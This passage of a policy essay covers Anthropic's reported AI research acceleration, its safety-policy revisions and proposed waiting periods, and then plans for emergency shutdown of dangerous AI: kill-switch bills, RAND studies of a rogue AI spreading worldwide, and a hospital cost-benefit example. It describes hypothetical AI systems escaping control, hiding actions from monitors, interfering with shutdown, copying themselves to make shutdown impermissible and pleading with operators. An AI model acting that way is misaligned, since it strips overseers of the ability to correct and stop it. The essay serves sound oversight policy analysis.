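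The evidence behind METR's estimate is less precise than the word "doubled" suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on one composite test score, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It also reports that METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that they subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

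Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

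The company may also have crossed the threshold months earlier. METR calculated that its private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that time was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not met it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had met it by then. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence.

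Anthropic's decision was less clear-cut than that of a sailor who sees water coming through a door. The company had to judge whether a disputed statistic was above or below 2, with a public share sale approaching. It deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast when it could have argued for waiting. But Zinner found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, only a sentence in a financial filing. Investors can sue a company that misstates important risks in such a filing, so Anthropic may have disclosed the news when it did more because of securities law than because of its safety policy.

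### What the policy then required

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic is committed to measures of its own. It plans ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and a stronger internal team for finding ways around its safeguards. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by its own staff and models. It must publish risk reports covering these measures, with at least one outside reviewer.

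A halt would follow only under the appendix. Anthropic was arguably ahead, but a lead is not clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic then decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The threshold had not required this wait. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presented both as voluntary steps toward the law he wants.

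Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have faced a stricter choice. That version had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company had promised not to go ahead without the safeguards it required. The two thresholds used different baselines, so the events of November might not have triggered the old one. But the February revision ruled out that choice about nine months before the company might have faced it. Apollo's managers similarly gave up the sealed capsule long before anyone flew to the Moon.

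### Learning from experience, or losing the will to stop

Anthropic (2026) said the February revision came from more than two years in which it had "learned a great deal". Some of its changes fit that description well. The company found that fixed tests went out of date as methods improved, and that a three-month schedule made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of better ones. In July 2026 it clarified that the research threshold would not be met if AI were helping a great deal but overall progress was still steady or slowing. Correcting a rule with a badly placed trigger is not a sign of weakness.

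Competition is harder to count as new information. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped the pause. But the company foresaw reckless rivals in 2023 and wrote an exemption for that case. It also writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". If nothing unforeseen happened, dropping the promise looks like time inconsistency.

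Weak regulation is more likely to have been a real surprise. A company that promised in 2023 to halt could have expected governments to impose the same duty on everyone by 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But none of those laws required rivals to pause as Anthropic had promised to.

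By contrast, new information that AI is advancing faster than expected is a reason to tighten a promise to stop, just as faster flooding is a reason to tighten an order about closing a door. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Amodei wrote in September that the pace since roughly the summer had helped convince him that the industry must slow down.

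A more sympathetic reading is that Anthropic chose the best promise it would actually keep, as Strotz advised people to do when they can't bind themselves. If its leaders had privately concluded that they would never pause alone, it was more honest to publish that in February than to let people rely on the old wording until November. The revision also added checks, including outside review of risk reports. Still, people had relied on the earlier promise, and some had defended the company because of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" and reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

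### Whether stopping alone is futile

Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this defeats the case for stopping depends on how rivals and governments would respond. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if everyone continues, 12% if only the most careful company stops, and 2% if all of them stop. If x is the chance that one company's halt leads the rest to stop, halting alone lowers the risk when

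2x + 12(1 − x) < 10

so x has to be above 20%. Someone who thinks a halt by a leading company would shock governments into acting could easily believe that. Someone who expects rivals to hire the idle staff and carry on would not. Most of the disagreement about unilateral stopping is a disagreement about x, and nobody has good evidence for it, because no leading company has ever tried a long halt.

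The 2023 promise might also have influenced rivals before anyone reached a threshold. A rival that believes a competitor will stop at a known point has less reason to cut corners to keep up beyond that point, but it could also see a chance to take the lead. Anthropic's conditional promise doesn't give rivals that chance, and in principle it rewards them for being careful, since Anthropic would then be careful too. In practice, the promise depends on strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic's own redactions show how reluctant companies are to provide it.

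### A legal waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress turn some of this restraint into law. His plan includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

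The wait applies automatically, like the time lock on Schelling's bank vault, so nobody has to decide under competitive pressure that a model is too dangerous to use. Evaluators can use the time to look for problems.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new generation of models with the last one's help, then has to wait before using it and makes no progress in the meantime. If the company's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, a 14-day wait would reduce it to about 1.8 times the old rate, a 60-day wait to about 1.3 times, and a 90-day wait to about 1.1 times. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model. But the wait would matter more as development got faster. Even if building a new generation took no time, a company could produce only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

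Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore far weaker than the one it wants Congress to impose. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh notes that the share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delays would cost little, or that the proposed law would hold back competitors.

Critics suspect the second. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, and for that reason objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

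The charge of self-interest is plausible, but the plan could still be good. A waiting period restrains the leading company first, because only a company with a much stronger new model has to wait, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. Costly audits and paperwork are more likely than a waiting period to protect large companies from small ones. Changing who makes the decisions would address Karpf's objection better than dropping the wait, and most of Amodei's proposals would move decisions out of the companies.

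Mowshowitz had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. The six-week delay is some evidence against that reading, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause of 2023, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

### What would bind a company more firmly

Schelling's house buyer could not rely on a bet that someone else could cancel for a modest sum. Most existing devices meant to hold AI companies to their promises to stop have the same weakness.

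| Device | Status in December 2026 | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | In force | The board, after consulting the company's trust |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted | Anthropic |
| Board majority elected by the trust | In force | Founders and employees together |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Promised by December 31 | The companies, since the accord is voluntary |
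| California's law on safety frameworks | In force | The legislature, though companies can revise their frameworks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed | Congress, if it becomes law |
| Regulator with power to block models | Proposed | The regulator or Congress, if it becomes law |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to lose from a halt than executives do. Under the company's safety policy, if Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead largely because rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report justifying that decision. This is the strongest safeguard in the policy because it covers the excuse a company would be most likely to use.

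But the trust is only consulted when the board rewrites the policy, so the board could remove the lock without the trust's consent. Mowshowitz also found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust and doubts that it functions as a safety body at all.

Outside auditors would make it harder for a company to misjudge its own position. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that, so the first auditors may start work without them.

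METR's evaluators kept control of their conclusions and published a figure less reassuring than Anthropic's August report, but they could not publish most of their evidence and had no power to stop anything. Auditors also have a reason not to offend a company that hires and pays them. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address this by excluding anyone with a financial interest in the company, but other companies don't have to adopt the same rules.

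California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them if they don't follow it. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it can avoid a penalty by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. Anthropic keeps the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

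A regulator with the power to block a model would do the most to counter the argument that stopping is futile, since it could stop every company in its jurisdiction at once. It could not stop developers abroad, and it might give way under pressure, as governments often do when an industry is important to the economy. But its officials would not lose their own fortunes by blocking a model.

Congress has not created such a regulator. The news site Transformer reported on December 4 that members had put forward three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three, would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

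## Plans for the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system

An emergency shutdown, unlike a halt in development, takes away a system that people are already using, and sometimes the machines and networks it runs on. By December 2026 legislators had proposed several laws on emergency shutdowns, and researchers had studied shutdowns ranging from a single model to the whole internet. These proposals and studies deal mainly with who can give the order and whether the shutdown would work, and much less with the people who depend on the system.

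### Who the people inside would be

The largest group affected by a shutdown would probably be people who rely on the system without having chosen it, such as a patient whose hospital uses it to check prescriptions or a customer whose bank uses it to approve payments. Cutting a network or a power line would also affect people who have never used the AI. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for one.

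Staff at a sealed data center should be safer than the comparison with a virus laboratory suggests, because an AI system can't leave the building in a worker's blood as a virus can. There would be little reason to lock workers in, since guards can let them out while the network cables stay unplugged, as long as nobody carries out a storage drive.

Anyone the AI threatens also counts as inside. If an AI controlled a hospital's equipment and threatened to turn it off, a shutdown order might provoke the harm it was meant to prevent, and officials would face much the same choice as prison negotiators. The AI itself might also count as inside, if it has interests that a shutdown would harm.

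### Shutdown laws for a single model

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly stop the training, the finished model, and any modified copies the developer controlled, and to describe in detail when it would do so. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines a customer was using.

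The bill would have required developers carrying out a shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement was weaker than a rescue exemption because it did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model on. A developer could have cited it to defend almost any delay, or could have cut off a hospital and still claimed to have considered the risk.

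Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. SB 53, the law California passed the next year, has no shutdown requirement. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish how they would respond to such incidents.

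The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in medicine and hiring. The button must halt the system in a safe state, which is useful for anyone who depends on it. These requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing, but this is a power to regulate products rather than an emergency plan.

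Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His resulting executive order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*).

Britain's government rejected a similar proposal that month. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument about a system attacking Britain from abroad, but a poor one about a system giving dangerous advice in British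 hospitals, because switching it off there would protect the patients whatever happened in other countries.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that an advanced model had hacked another AI company days earlier. The bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to suspend individual users, cut off all access, or shut a system down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident".

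Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The secretary therefore wouldn't have to wait for deaths, but would have to conclude that something had already gone wrong.

The bill's provisions for people who depend on the system apply mostly at the planning stage. Officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But when the secretary issues an emergency order, the bill only requires the action to be proportionate to the incident. It doesn't mention weighing the harm the shutdown itself would cause.

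The company would have to notify users as soon as practicable after receiving the order, so a hospital might get the warning and lose the system at about the same time. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the bill had raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating.

The bill also has a large gap, because it covers only companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. In an article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. No company could switch off those downloaded copies, even if the law required it to.

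### Who could actually switch it off

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if an AI escaped its operator's control and the United States decided to cut its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Cutting power is the last of six steps the paper describes. The table lists the steps, who would take them, and roughly who would lose service.

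| Step | Who acts | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | Nobody |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Users of that system |
| Shut down the model | Developer | All users of the model |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | All customers of the data center |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Everyone who relies on those connections |
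| Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | The facility, and perhaps its neighbors |

The later steps generally harm more people who have nothing to do with the AI, and are not always more effective. In two recent events, for example, data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms won't act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. They also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

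Their conclusion applies to moderately dangerous systems, when officials know where the system is running but its developer can't switch it off. In a worse emergency, officials might ignore the law. That could save lives, but utility workers would have to decide whether to obey an order that might be illegal, as German fighter crews would if a minister told them to shoot down an airliner.

A shutdown at any of these levels can be narrow or broad. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network provider can block one address or many. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive action that would stop the incident. This is sensible if officials know where the system is running, but otherwise the narrowest action may be a guess, and a wrong guess lets the system run longer.

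### Shutting down a system that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer (2025) considered a much worse case, in which the AI has spread around the world and is an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government. Vermeer looked only at options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

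One plan is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, but power grids might be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

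Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control of water and power systems. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The government could take control of the large carriers that direct traffic between networks, but many are outside the United States. It could disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the directory's 12 main operators are based in the United States, but a capable AI might not need a directory designed for people. The third way is to physically disconnect the whole internet, which would be impossible to do in time because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

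Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

The last option is to release other software against the dangerous AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising and less destructive than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunting program might have to be so independent that people could lose control of it as well.

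Vermeer describes the harm to bystanders in words such as "massive" and "severe" but doesn't estimate deaths or costs, so the inequality from the first section is hard to apply without assuming a figure. Suppose a worldwide pulse attack killed 1% of humanity through failures of power, water and medical care. Counting only people now alive, it would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one percentage point. It might instead raise that chance, since people would be fighting the AI without electricity or communications. Vermeer similarly says that the attack must hurt the AI's prospects more than humanity's.

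He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, so preventing such a crisis matters most. He left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and expects them to be better where officials can identify the targets.

### What officials did in an exercise

RAND also ran four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants managed such a crisis while playing the president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

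The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

The best response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, players wanted to prepare for further aggression, but if an AI had gone rogue, they wanted China's help to contain it. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they settled on measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting critical infrastructure.

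Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted the government could. They asked for a list of what to unplug first, ways to shut down particular systems rather than everything, and backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. They also said the United States had not done the thinking needed for a detailed response plan.

This is decent evidence of gaps in planning, because even people with government experience found them obvious. It is weak evidence about whether officials would go through with a shutdown, since nobody in the room had to face the family of a patient who died because of the shutdown.

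### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI did reverse one real withdrawal of a model. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to think of it as a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within days they did.

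OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

The August decision was commercial, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a dangerous model switched off. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4o was an emergency, and bringing it back cost little and pleased customers. Changing course was reasonable if OpenAI had learned that people valued the model more than it expected.

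The episode does show how quickly pressure can build. Users complained within hours, even though they had access to a newer model. After a real emergency shutdown, hospitals might complain that patients were dying, and they might be right. Meanwhile, the danger that justified the shutdown might have been seen by only a few engineers.

Notice and a gradual decline in use may have made the second withdrawal easier, but OpenAI had also stopped offering GPT-4o to most users by then, which helps explain why so few chose it. An emergency would leave no time for notice or a gradual decline in use.

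### A hospital network and an uncertain alarm

Suppose a hospital network uses an AI system to check prescriptions and decide which patients need urgent attention. An alarm suggests that the system has begun to pursue a goal of its own, and investigators need two days to find out whether this is true. If it is, and the system stays on for those two days, 100 patients will die.

Switching it off also endangers patients. If staff have no practiced way of working without it, each of the network's 10,000 patients faces an extra 0.2% risk of death over the two days, so s × L is 20 expected deaths. If they have a tested manual fallback, the extra risk is 0.02%, and s × L is 2.

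The other side of the inequality depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose the system becomes dangerous in 10 weeks out of 10,000, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those 10. If it also sounds in 1% of the safe weeks, that adds about 100 false alarms. Then 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are genuine, so ignoring an alarm leads to about 8 deaths on average.

| False alarms, as a share of safe weeks | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Average deaths if the system stays on | Best choice without a fallback (20 deaths) | Best choice with a tested fallback (2 deaths) |
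|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1.8 | Leave it on | Almost even |
| 1% | 8% | 8 | Leave it on | Shut it down |
| 0.1% | 47% | 47 | Shut it down | Shut it down |

In the middle row, the answer depends on whether the hospital has a fallback. The hospital should switch the system off only if there is more than a 20% chance that the alarm is genuine, but 2% is enough if it has a fallback. A hospital that practices working without AI can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

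Even when shutting down is the right choice, it will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. In the middle row, the hospital would have a shutdown roughly every two years, and about 11 of every 12 would follow a false alarm. Managers who judged each shutdown by its result would soon make the mistake of wanting to end the shutdowns, and they could cite the patients harmed by false alarms as evidence.

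These numbers are invented, but computer failures do kill hospital patients. Hannah Neprash, an economist, and two colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Such an attack can disable records, laboratories and scheduling at once, so losing one AI system should be less deadly, at least while doctors remember how to work without it. If they rely on it for ten years, a written fallback plan may be of little use. Switching the system off for an occasional shift would keep them in practice, though each drill would also carry some risk.

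A hospital could also switch to another AI system, as a laboratory can move an exposed worker to a second contained space. An earlier version from the same company would be the easiest replacement, but it might have the same fault. A model from a different company would be less likely to share that fault, but the hospital would need to have tested it beforehand.

### Whether the AI's interests count

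Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences or interests. If one does, switching it off might harm it, and the right side of the inequality would need another term for that harm.

The harm would probably be smaller if people could restart the system. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order, probably so that investigators could study them. Keeping the weights would allow both a restart and an investigation, although somebody could steal them or restart the model too soon.

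Counting the AI's interests raises a problem that doesn't arise with sailors. A company may run a million copies of a model at once. If each copy counted as much as a person, L would be enormous, and a system could make its own shutdown impermissible by making more copies of itself. The copies may still have moral claims, since people don't lose theirs when there are too many people to save. But the problem is a reason to prefer a reversible shutdown, which may do each copy very little harm, and to avoid deleting anything until investigators understand what happened.

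An AI might also plead with its operator. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people begging for their lives, so a plea would be poor evidence that the system had anything to lose. It might still affect the operator, since the users who wanted GPT-4o back were attached to a system that was not asking them to save it.

### Apollo as a precedent

According to the Deccan Herald, Dagomar Degroot, the historian of the Apollo quarantine, thinks that people working on climate change, nuclear weapons and AI tend to play down existential risks, as NASA did. The newspaper also describes a 1965 memo in which a NASA official wrote that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination, even if this changed a mission's weight, cost or schedule. NASA still let the capsule vent into the open air four years later.

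The comparison with AI is a passing remark, and it only partly fits the facts of 2026. NASA told the public that its quarantine would work, whereas the heads of several AI companies have openly warned of catastrophe. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults also saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. A closer parallel is Anthropic's original promise to pause, which, like the memo, came before it was clear what would have to be given up to keep it.

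### Where the comparison with other hazards fails

Closing a watertight door holds back any water that has not yet come through, but copies of an AI system may already be running elsewhere before anyone orders a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it and act. The people who depended on the system would then suffer all the harm of the shutdown for little benefit.

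How much a surviving copy matters depends on what makes the AI dangerous. If the danger is that a hospital's AI controls prescriptions, disconnecting it protects the patients even if a copy survives elsewhere. But disconnecting the hospital may achieve almost nothing if the AI can attack computers anywhere. The possibility of copies is also a reason to act early, although that is when the evidence is weakest and a false alarm is most likely.

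Unlike water or a virus, a capable AI system could also learn the shutdown rule and respond to it. A public exemption for hospitals would reveal to the AI, or to anyone misusing it, which systems officials are reluctant to turn off. Officials could keep the rule secret, but then hospitals couldn't prepare for a shutdown. A policy of refusing all concessions might not help either, because nobody knows whether an AI would respond to it as a prisoner might.

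An exemption can cause trouble even if the AI has no plans. A model that runs hospitals and power stations would be harder to shut down than its competitors, so its developer would have a reason to sell to them. Hospitals that expected the government to spare their system would have less reason to pay for a manual fallback. In an emergency, so many people would depend on the system that leaving it on would seem to the government like the only humane choice. Similarly, people in Kydland and Prescott's example build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them. A better rule would require every hospital that uses such a system to show regularly that it can manage without the system.

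An AI emergency is also harder to recognize than water coming through a door. The players in RAND's exercise knew that people had died, but they didn't learn that an AI was responsible until a week had passed in the scenario. In a real case, experts might disagree for much longer, and some of the evidence could come from the suspected system. Officials could agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to justify a shutdown, but they would be guessing about a kind of emergency that nobody has seen.

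Finally, the people who decide whether to shut down an AI system may gain from waiting, because the company earns money every day the system stays on. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a fine of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeyed an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so shutting down all its models would cost it about nine times the maximum fine, and the fine alone would not make it cheaper to obey. Most orders would probably cover only one model, though, and a court could also compel a company to obey.

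The bill does more to keep appeals from delaying a shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. However, the secretary would have no deadline for issuing the order in the first place, and might prefer to wait, since officials who act on a false alarm can expect blame for every patient harmed by the shutdown.
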